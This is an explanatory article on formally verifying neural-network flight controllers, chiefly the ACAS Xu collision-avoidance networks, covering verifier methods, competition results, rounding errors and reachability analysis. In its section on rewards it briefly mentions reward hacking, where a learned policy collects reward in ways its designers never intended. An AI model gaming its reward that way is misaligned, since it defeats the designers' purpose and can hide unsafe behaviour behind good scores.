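# Formal verification of learned controllers for autonomous aircraft, and the problem of stating acceptable risk

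## Learned flight controllers and what it means to verify one

A flight controller turns measurements of an aircraft's situation into commands, such as a motor speed, a turn rate or an instruction to climb. Engineers have mostly built controllers from equations that they chose and can analyse. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the network does well on examples or in simulation. The trained controller can fly very well, but nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and reading the numbers does not reveal it.

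Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model allows. Tests and simulations cover only the cases that someone runs. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) tested their networks in 10 million simulated encounters between aircraft but concluded that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

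A proof applies to a model, so its value depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft, its sensors and the other traffic. It also needs a property to prove, which is hard to choose because no aircraft is perfectly safe. Somebody has to say how much risk is acceptable, in terms exact enough for a proof. Researchers have worked on both problems mostly in airborne collision avoidance, where an on-board system gives advice on how to steer clear of another aircraft.

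### Networks, policies and rewards

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums, adds constants and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, write the computation of layer k as

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = f(W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾),

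where the matrix W and the vector b hold the numbers that training adjusts. In the networks that verification tools most often analyse, f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: f(z) = max(0, z). It lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes the network piecewise linear. For any fixed pattern of units that pass their input on and units that output zero, the whole network collapses into one linear formula, which a proof can handle with ordinary algebra. The trouble is the number of patterns, which can double with every unit added.

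A controller implements a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. The state is the set of quantities that describe the situation, such as positions, speeds and headings. Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain a policy. The learner tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to favour actions that led to higher rewards. Formally, it looks for the policy π that maximises the expected total reward, E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t.

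In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) trained a network with three layers of 64 units to fly a Delft University of Technology racing quadcopter through a course of gates. The reward combined several weighted terms, including one for keeping the gates in view, and a penalty of weight 10 for crashing. Guido de Croon, one of the team, told Live Science (*World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*) that they trained the network in simulation because this kind of training needs something like millions of tries.

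The expectation in that formula is an average, so a policy can score well and still crash. Suppose a collision-avoidance policy earns a reward of 1 for every encounter it survives and −10 for every crash, and it crashes once in a million encounters. Its average reward is 0.999989. A more cautious policy that never crashes but earns only 0.9999 each time, perhaps because it turns away slightly more than it has to, scores lower, so training would pick the one that crashes. A high average limits how often crashes can happen in the simulator, but it doesn't show whether a fatal state exists or where it lies, and the policy could reach such a state far more often in a different mix of encounters. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also describes reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way its designers never intended.

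Simulated averages can also mislead when the simulator does not match reality. The six MonoRace networks all completed roughly 90% of their simulated runs. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes poorly because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors of the drone's vision system. The most reliable network succeeded in 88.4% of 43 real flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attributed most of its mishaps to development or hardware faults.

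### The control loop

A network on its own only maps numbers to numbers. It becomes a controller inside a loop, which runs as follows.

1. Sensors measure the aircraft and its surroundings. The MonoRace drone takes 90 camera images a second and reads its accelerometer 1,000 times a second.
2. Software combines the measurements into an estimate of the state.
3. The network receives the estimate and outputs a command.
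4. The aircraft holds that command until the next update.
5. Meanwhile the aircraft moves, and so does everything around it. The new situation gives the sensors something new to measure.

Step 4 matters more than it may seem. The MonoRace network issues motor commands 500 times a second, so at its top speed of 28 metres per second the drone travels less than 6 centimetres between commands. Collision avoidance advisories come about a second apart. In that second, two aircraft flying straight at each other at 438 and 414 feet per second, speeds researchers have used in verifying such a system, get 852 feet closer.

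Even with a good network, an aircraft can be lost because of errors in step 2. One MonoRace network crashed in two of seven flights, both times because hard manoeuvres had pushed the accelerometer past its limit and corrupted the state estimate. Bahnam and colleagues note that their network relies on a perfect estimate. Such a network may output a sensible command for the state it received, but the drone can still hit a gate if its actual position differs from the estimate.

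### Where learned controllers fly today

Most recent flights of learned controllers on full-size aircraft are military experiments. Helsing, a German defence company, trained an agent called Centaur by self-play reinforcement learning, in which the learner practises against copies of itself. Taylor (2025), in *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter*, reports that Centaur controlled a Swedish Gripen E on 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Taylor writes that the agent issued fire commands, but Saab (2025), the aircraft's maker, wrote that it cued the pilot to fire. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that Saab has since flown its own agent, also trained in simulation. According to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*,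 operational testing or use may be only months away.

In the United States, the main testbed has been the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights, in which an AI agent flew using data from an infrared sensor. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has moved the work to converted standard F-16s, where a pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can switch back to manual control (DARPA, 2026). DARPA's announcement does not describe how the agent was trained, so it is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

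Racing drones offer better-documented examples. MonoRace beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. In January 2026, however, the champion pilot MinChan Kim narrowly won the human-against-AI final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

In civil aviation, by contrast, nearly all the learned systems reviewed in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) perceive or advise but do not steer the aircraft. The reviewed systems cover visual landing guidance, runway detection, runway debris detection and air traffic management support. The civil system closest to a learned controller, which is also the one verification researchers have worked on most, was not produced by reinforcement learning.

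### ACAS X and the networks that imitate it

ACAS X is a family of airborne collision avoidance systems intended to replace the current generation, TCAS II. ACAS Xa is for crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu is for uncrewed ones. NASA flight-tested ACAS Xu on its Ikhana drone in 2014. The systems are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The head-on pair above covers more than 500 feet horizontally between one advisory and the next.

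The designers of ACAS X describe an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost for every step, with the costs set by the designers. Dynamic programming then computes a score Q for each action in each state, in essence by solving

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

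The score of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected score of acting as well as possible afterwards. Reinforcement learning often estimates these scores by trial and error. Here the probabilities are known, so the computer can calculate the scores directly, state by state, and store them in a table.

The table for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu has seven state variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and left or right turns at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the highest score. Because sensors are imperfect, it weighs the scores over several plausible states.

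The table that dynamic programming produces takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues started from a version thinned by a factor of 180, which still held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes. They judged that a size under 120 megabytes would suit older avionics. The latest variants of one current flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory, according to Christensen and colleagues.

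Julian and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the table using supervised learning, which compares the network's five scores for each state with the table's and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Squared error was a poor measure of that difference because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error can change the advice. A test network trained with squared error reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. A loss that penalized errors more heavily when they changed the order of the scores raised this to 90–94%.

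One large network would have been too slow, so they trained 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each takes the remaining five variables as inputs. Across 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, a difference too small to conclude much from. The networks reversed the direction of their advice in 3.1% of encounters, against 2.7% for the table.

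Networks of this type became the standard test case for verification tools. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, describes the benchmark as 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units in six layers. Results on them are easy to misread. The ACAS Xu networks in the verification literature are research prototypes that learned to imitate a table, without reinforcement learning. They are not the system that aircraft carry or that the ACAS Xu standard defines. HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions for horizontal and vertical advice, differ from that system even more. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full specifications cover state spaces up to 10,000 times larger than the HCAS and VCAS tables.

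A more basic difference is that an imitation has a reference answer for every state in the table, so a verifier can check whether the network agrees with it. A controller like MonoRace has no such reference, so someone has to state separately what correct behaviour would be.

### What a proof claims

That statement is the specification, the precisely stated property that the system must satisfy. Engineers often write specifications in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. With h for the horizontal and v for the vertical distance between two aircraft, the requirement that no NMAC ever occurs is

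□(h > 500 ft ∨ v > 100 ft),

where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ∨ means "or". Signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous quantities, can limit the requirement to a stretch of time, say the next 60 seconds. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a single violation. Falsification is good at finding faults, but a search that comes up empty proves nothing.

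A verifier is sound if it never reports that an unsafe model is safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety, but completeness is also desirable, because a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Neither property guarantees that the model resembles the aircraft.

Open-loop verification proves something about the network's inputs and outputs alone. An example would be that whenever an intruder is close and directly ahead, the network does not output "clear of conflict"; a well-known set of ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks is of this general kind. Closed-loop verification puts the network back into the control loop and asks where the aircraft can go over time. Teuber and colleagues write such a claim in the form

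initial conditions → [(controller; motion for at most T seconds)*] safe,

where the star means any number of repetitions. If the initial conditions hold, the system stays safe however many times the controller acts and the aircraft then moves.

They argue that open-loop analysis cannot by itself establish safety, because it leaves out how the aircraft move. For example, a network could always order a turn when an intruder is near, but alternate between left and right every second. Each advisory would satisfy "order a turn when an intruder is near", but the aircraft would fly more or less straight and hit the intruder.

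### Three places where verification can enter

The first opportunity comes after training. In post-training verification, engineers try to prove that a finished controller meets its specification, without influencing how it learned. If the proof fails, they get a counterexample or only an "unknown" result, and must decide what to do about it.

Verification can also be part of training. The verifier checks the controller while it is still learning, and its results, such as the states in which the property fails, are used in the next round of training. This is usually called verification in the loop, where the loop is the training loop. It is easily confused with closed-loop verification, which concerns the control loop and can be done during or after training. Press material also uses "loop" in phrases that do not refer to a proof. Lockheed Martin calls the X-62A intercepts a closed-loop test,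 meaning that live sensor data drove the agent's commands in flight, and DARPA calls the supervising pilot a human on the loop.

Finally, in run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks each of the learned controller's commands during flight and can replace it with a safe one. The proof then concerns the monitor and its fallback, which are usually much simpler than the network. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the X-62A programme has tested safety rules based on a similar idea, which keep an autonomous agent within limits that its users set.

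A single design can use more than one of these. Christensen and colleagues compare a trained network with the HCAS or VCAS table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks this list of corrections before using the network. In their best configurations, the network handled at least 97% of the table's entries and the list supplied the rest, so the combination matches the table at every grid point. Aircraft also fly between the grid points, which the comparison did not cover.

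## Proving properties of the neural network on its own

A neural network verifier can cover the infinitely many inputs between grid points, because it works on whole regions of inputs. In open-loop verification, the user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet, and the verifier searches the region for an input that breaks the condition. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds everywhere in the region.

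### Bounding and splitting

A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units the network is linear, so linear programming, the standard method for problems made of linear equations and inequalities, can settle the question quickly. Checking every pattern this way is infeasible, because a network with 300 units, the size used for ACAS Xu, has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method for solving it stays fast in the worst case.

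In practice, most patterns cannot occur within a given region, and a verifier can rule them out in bulk by bounding the numbers inside the network. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 2 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value from the bounds on its inputs, layer by layer through the network.

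- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, because x does.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The range [−1, 2] includes negative numbers, so the proof fails even though the property is true. For y to reach −1, ReLU(x) would have to be 0 and ReLU(x − 1) would have to be 1, but the first requires x = 0 and the second requires x = 2. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for both receiving the same x.

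The unit ReLU(x − 1) is undecided because it is off below x = 1 and on above it, so the verifier splits the region there. Between 0 and 1, that unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at least 0. Between 1 and 2, both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output is never negative in either half, which proves the property.

Modern verifiers put off splitting by using tighter bounds. If the input z of an undecided unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU(z) stays below the straight line that joins its two ends:

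ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example z = x − 1, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2. Therefore y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative, and the proof needs no split. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z). In the example, α = 0 gives y ≤ x, which allows y to be as large as 2, but α = 1 gives y ≤ 1, the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, as its developers explain in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

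For larger networks, most verifiers combine these steps in a scheme called branch and bound.

1. Search for a counterexample, often by following the network's gradients towards a violation.
2. If none turns up, bound the outputs over the whole region. If the bounds meet the condition, the region is finished.
3. If they don't, split the region in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by assuming that one undecided unit is on in one part and off in the other.
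4. Repeat on each part until all are finished, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

This method is sound as long as every bound contains all the values it is supposed to contain. For a ReLU network, splitting on units can also make it complete, because there are finitely many units and the problem becomes linear once each is fixed as active or inactive. Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them, like the five of an ACAS Xu network, but less well for images, which have thousands. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits on inputs for small networks and on units for large ones.

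### Reluplex and the ten ACAS Xu properties

Before 2017, specialised tools had handled only networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues tried their method, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early ACAS Xu prototype, each with 300 ReLU units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. It represents each unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Often, after splits on about 10% of the units, tighter bounds settled the rest. On eight simple trial queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

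The main experiment used ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀. In these networks the lowest score marks the preferred advisory, the opposite of the convention for Q above. In the table, "clear" means "clear of conflict", and the times are totals over all networks that Reluplex solved.

| | Situation | Required output | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear" below a set limit | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 h |
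| φ₂ | As φ₁ | "Clear" never has the worst score | False on 35 networks, proved on 1 | 23 h |
| φ₃ | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Not "clear" | Proved on 42 networks | 8 h |
| φ₄ | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | Not "clear" | Proved on 42 networks | 3 h |
| φ₅ | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved | 5 h |
| φ₆ | Intruder far away | "Clear" | Proved | 50 h |
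| φ₇ | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out | – |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | "Clear" or weak left | False | 11 h |
| φ₉ | Intruder near, last advisory weak right | Strong left turn | Proved | 28 h |
| φ₁₀ | Intruder far away, last advisory strong left | "Clear" | Proved | 6 h |

Katz and colleagues responded differently to the two false properties. For φ₈, the counterexample was an input on which the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. For φ₂, they decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so when a turn is already under way, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even though the intruder is far off. A counterexample shows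 only that the network violates the property, and somebody who understands the application has to decide which of them to change.

### Local robustness

Some properties need much less knowledge of aviation. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory at every nearby input x′, where nearby means that ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, so no single input value differs by more than δ. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points, with δ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the points the network was robust for every δ they tried. At the other two it was robust for 0.025 but not for 0.05. Proofs for larger δ took much longer. At one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

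Local robustness is popular because it's easy to write down, and most image benchmarks use some form of it. But it only concerns whether the advice changes, so a network that gave the same wrong advice throughout the neighbourhood of an input would pass. A failure can also be harmless, because a collision avoidance network has to switch from "clear of conflict" to a turn somewhere, and no input right next to that switch can be robust. Katz and colleagues expected that people would have to set the acceptable neighbourhood size, δ, separately for different inputs.

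They also defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network on any two inputs within δ of each other and requires every score from one copy to be within some ε of the same score from the other. This version is not restricted to a small region, but using two copies doubles the number of units. They could prove it only for small networks.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Seven teams took part in 2023 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023) and eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools. The organisers run the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists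 of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150 points.

The ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, now as 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved every instance, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out, with 139 properties proved and 47 refuted. Most of the refutations are presumably the violations of φ₂ that Katz and colleagues accepted, and the competition also applies some properties to networks that the original experiment left out, so the 47 refutations should not be read as 47 faults. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes bounds but never splits, solved 49.5% of the instances, which gives an idea of how much splitting contributes.

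α,β-CROWN won the regular track, solving 3,164 of its 3,373 instances, or about 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The table below gives the results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
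| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min | 100% |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 min | 100% |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 95% |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 (small colour images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% |

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million adjustable numbers, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The networks with up to 68 million have only five inputs, and the tools did better on them than on the much smaller CIFAR-100 networks. The percentages also depend on who chose the instances and how. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that a simple bounding method can verify. Another benchmark deliberately includes 18 instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, and the best tool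 solved 38 of the benchmark's 60 instances.

The benchmark on component life comes from Collins Aerospace, which has also studied formal methods with EASA, the European aviation regulator. It covers more varied properties than most benchmarks, including robustness, monotonicity (the prediction must move in the right direction when the inputs shift), and rules that keep the predicted life within an expected range for given inputs. In 2026 the organisers adopted a new specification language that can also express properties relating several networks or several runs of one network.

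For controllers like those in the previous section, network size no longer looks like the main obstacle. The MonoRace network has 192 hidden units, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, but it lacks a list of properties worth proving.

### What a proved property leaves out

A proof covers only the region specified in the property. The full definition of φ₃ is narrower than its summary in the table above. It applies only to head-on encounters in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 960 or more. The head-on pair in the previous section, at 438 and 414 feet per second, is too slow for φ₃ to apply. By volume, the φ₃ region is about one forty-millionth the size of the region for φ₇, which includes all directions and distances up to 60,760 feet. Property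 φ₇ is also the one on which Reluplex ran out of time.

φ₃ would not prevent an NMAC even in the encounters it covers. At a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second, which is about the time between two advisories. In that second, a turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft roughly 20 feet sideways, but it needs to move 500 feet. The warning has to come much earlier, and φ₃ doesn't require that. Checking φ₃ is a good way to catch a gross error in the network, but it doesn't establish that the aircraft will fly safely.

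Properties like these also concern one output at a time, so they don't rule out the alternating turns described in the previous section. In ACAS Xu, each advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so proofs about each network separately don't show where a sequence of advisories leads. The dispute over φ₂ arose because the output looked wrong by itself but acceptable once Katz and colleagues considered the previous advisory. Closed-loop analysis is needed to determine whether the whole sequence keeps two aircraft apart.

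Somebody also has to think of the properties, and networks that learn from examples often come without written requirements. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that extracts candidate properties from the network itself. The tool records which units are on and off for many known inputs, and uses a decision tree to find patterns that go with a particular output. For each pattern, it then uses Marabou, a later verifier from the developers of Reluplex, to try to prove that every input with that pattern leads to that output.

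The proof step matters because a pattern can hold on all the training data and still be false. In one example with handwritten digits, a pattern that was right for every training image was right for only 94.7% of the test images that matched it. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region and tries again. It may have to shrink the region to a single known input, where the proof must succeed but is of little use. Properties found this way describe what the network does, so for a collision avoidance system, someone would still have to judge whether the network should behave that way.

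### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. A computer normally uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and it rounds after every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. A network computes thousands of such sums, and different processors and software libraries may add them in different orders.

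Rounding errors in the verifier can make its proof wrong. Exact arithmetic would avoid this, but Katz and colleagues found it at least ten times slower, so Reluplex uses floating-point numbers. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increases confidence without guaranteeing soundness. The program that produced the ACAS Xu results therefore lacks the soundness guarantee that the algorithm has in theory.

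Even a correct proof about real numbers may not hold for the software on the aircraft, because the software rounds. Rounding could change the advice of an ACAS Xu network wherever its two best scores are nearly equal. A switch to "clear of conflict" would break a property such as "never clear of conflict here", even if the switch arguably hardly matters because the two advisories are almost equally good according to the table.

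A proof can allow for rounding error by including a margin. If rounding on the aircraft's computer changes no score by more than ε, it is enough to prove that some turning advisory beats "clear of conflict" by more than 2ε. Engineers would then need a reliable value of ε for that processor and code. PyRAT instead includes rounding error in the bounds it computes, though its developers claim this only for ordinary processors, not for the graphics processors that handle large networks.

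The competition has also had trouble with rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that overstepped the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output breaks the condition only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in these cases can still depend on how the software runs the network.

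Verifiers also have ordinary software bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool produced 955 of these failures, mostly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN produced one. A false proof is harder to notice than a false counterexample because the organisers can detect it only if another tool finds a violation or they already know the answer. The competition therefore includes artificial networks with known answers, and others with counterexamples hidden where the usual searches tend to miss them. Brix and colleagues report that in 2023 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou was unsound on one benchmark, because Marabou's commercial optimiser could report that no solution existed for problems that should have had counterexamples.

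For safety work, it would be better if the verifier wrote out its proof in a form that a small, separate program could check, because then only the checker would have to be trustworthy. Several groups are working on this, and the organisers want to make such proofs compulsory in the long term.

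## Computing where the controlled aircraft can go

A closed-loop verifier checks whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart by computing a reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from given starting states. If the set contains no NMAC, none of those starting states leads to one. Like an open-loop verifier, a closed-loop verifier calculates with whole regions instead of single points.

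### From one update to the next

The simplest region is a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. Forward reachability begins with a box of initial states and steps through the control loop one update at a time.

1. Enclose the commands. Using the bounding methods from the previous section, the tool finds every command that the network could give for some state in the box.
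2. Enclose the motion. For each of those commands, the tool computes a box that contains every state the system could pass through before the next update, and a smaller box for the moment of the update itself.
3. Test for safety. If the larger box touches the unsafe set, the proof fails for this start.
4. Otherwise, repeat from step 1 with the smaller box.

In symbols, let N(B) be the commands that the tool finds for a box B, and T the time between updates. If the aircraft holds command u, let D(B, u) be the box for the motion during the next T seconds and M(B, u) the box for the moment when they end. With R₀ as the collection of starting boxes, the recurrence is

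Rⱼ₊₁ = { M(B, u) : B ∈ Rⱼ, u ∈ N(B) }.

If E is the set of unsafe states, the system is certified safe up to time qT when

D(B, u) ∩ E = ∅ for every B ∈ Rⱼ, every u ∈ N(B) and every j from 0 to q − 1.

The condition uses D because a collision can happen between updates. The certificate holds only until time qT. Proofs without a time limit need a further argument, which the next section gives.

Every box must contain the whole set it approximates. N(B) may therefore include commands that the network never gives, and M(B, u) may include states that the aircraft never enters. This over-approximation keeps the method sound but causes false alarms.

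### A false alarm, worked through

Suppose an intruder is flying level and the two aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 4 seconds. Let z be the height of our aircraft above the intruder, which starts between −50 and 50 feet. The controller checks z once a second. If z is at least 0, our aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second. Otherwise, it descends at the same rate. There is an NMAC if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when the 4 seconds are up.

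This controller is safe. An aircraft that starts 10 feet above the intruder ends 110 feet above it, and one that starts 10 feet below ends 110 feet below. The worst case is z = 0, where the aircraft ends with exactly 100 feet of vertical separation.

A tool that keeps a single box cannot prove this. The box [−50, 50] contains states where the controller climbs and states where it descends, so the tool must allow for both. Climbing moves the box to [−25, 75] and descending moves it to [−75, 25], and the smallest box that holds both is [−75, 75]. That box also straddles zero, so it grows again at the next step. The table compares this tool with one that first splits the starting box at zero.

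| Time | One box | Upper half | Lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | [−50, 50] | [0, 50] | [−50, 0] |
| 1 s | [−75, 75] | [25, 75] | [−75, −25] |
| 2 s | [−100, 100] | [50, 100] | [−100, −50] |
| 3 s | [−125, 125] | [75, 125] | [−125, −75] |
| 4 s | [−150, 150] | [100, 150] | [−150, −100] |

The lower half excludes zero, where the controller climbs. The single box ends covering the entire near mid-air collision (NMAC) zone, which is a false alarm. When the box is split, both halves end outside the zone, which proves the controller safe.

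The error comes from states like −25, which an aircraft could reach after one second only by climbing from −50, where the controller would have descended. The box doesn't record which states go with which command, so the tool carries the impossible states forward and adds more at every step. After 4 seconds, 200 of the 300 feet in the box are unreachable.

The tool could instead keep the climbing and descending boxes separate, which is called branching. That alone doesn't help here, because [−25, 75] still straddles zero and has to branch again. One branch climbs, descends, climbs and descends, which returns it to [−50, 50], although no real flight would do this. Branching can also produce too many boxes to track. Two commands can produce 2⁴ = 16 boxes in 4 seconds, and the five advisories of ACAS Xu could produce 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, in 20 seconds. Tools therefore merge boxes when there are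 too many, which brings back some impossible states.

Splitting worked well in the example because we knew where to cut. In an ACAS Xu network, the boundaries between advisories are complicated surfaces in five dimensions, so tools mostly cut everything into small pieces, which is meant to leave few pieces straddling a boundary. Halving a five-dimensional box in every dimension gives 32 boxes, and halving each of those the same way gives 1,024.

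### Forward proofs for collision avoidance

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied this procedure to the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude. The controlled aircraft flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600. An encounter starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet, the assumed sensor range, and ends when it leaves that range. They also allowed for computing time, so an advisory computed at one update takes effect at the next, a second later.

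A single starting box would not work, because a box that contains the whole circle of radius 8,000 feet also contains its centre, where the aircraft collide. The analysis therefore divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the intruder's headings into 316 slices, which gave 198,764 starting boxes. The tool tracked at most five boxes from each starting box, merging the closest pair with the same advisory whenever there were more. If verification failed for a starting box, the tool split it into eight and tried again, up to two times.

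After 12 days on a 24-core computer, the analysis had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The other 9.7% could contain real collisions, false alarms or both. Coverage was only about 75% for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. These percentages are shares of the starting set, in which a very unlikely encounter counts as much as a common one, so they are not probabilities of safe flight.

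The calculation can also divide the whole state space into fixed cells. For each cell, a network verifier lists the advisories the network could give there, and the equations of motion give the cells the aircraft could enter next. Irfan, Julian and colleagues did this in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* for networks trained on a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, with the speeds fixed at 186 feet per second for the drone and 142 for the intruder. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse and left the result inconclusive. With 34.6 million cells, they proved that the two aircraft would be at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation. For the table that the networks imitate, the same method guaranteed only 781 feet.

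These networks were not locally robust everywhere. In the sample that Irfan and colleagues checked, one network was robust in only 67% of the volume. Those failures evidently did not lead to collisions at the speeds studied, which supports the earlier point that a lack of robustness can be harmless.

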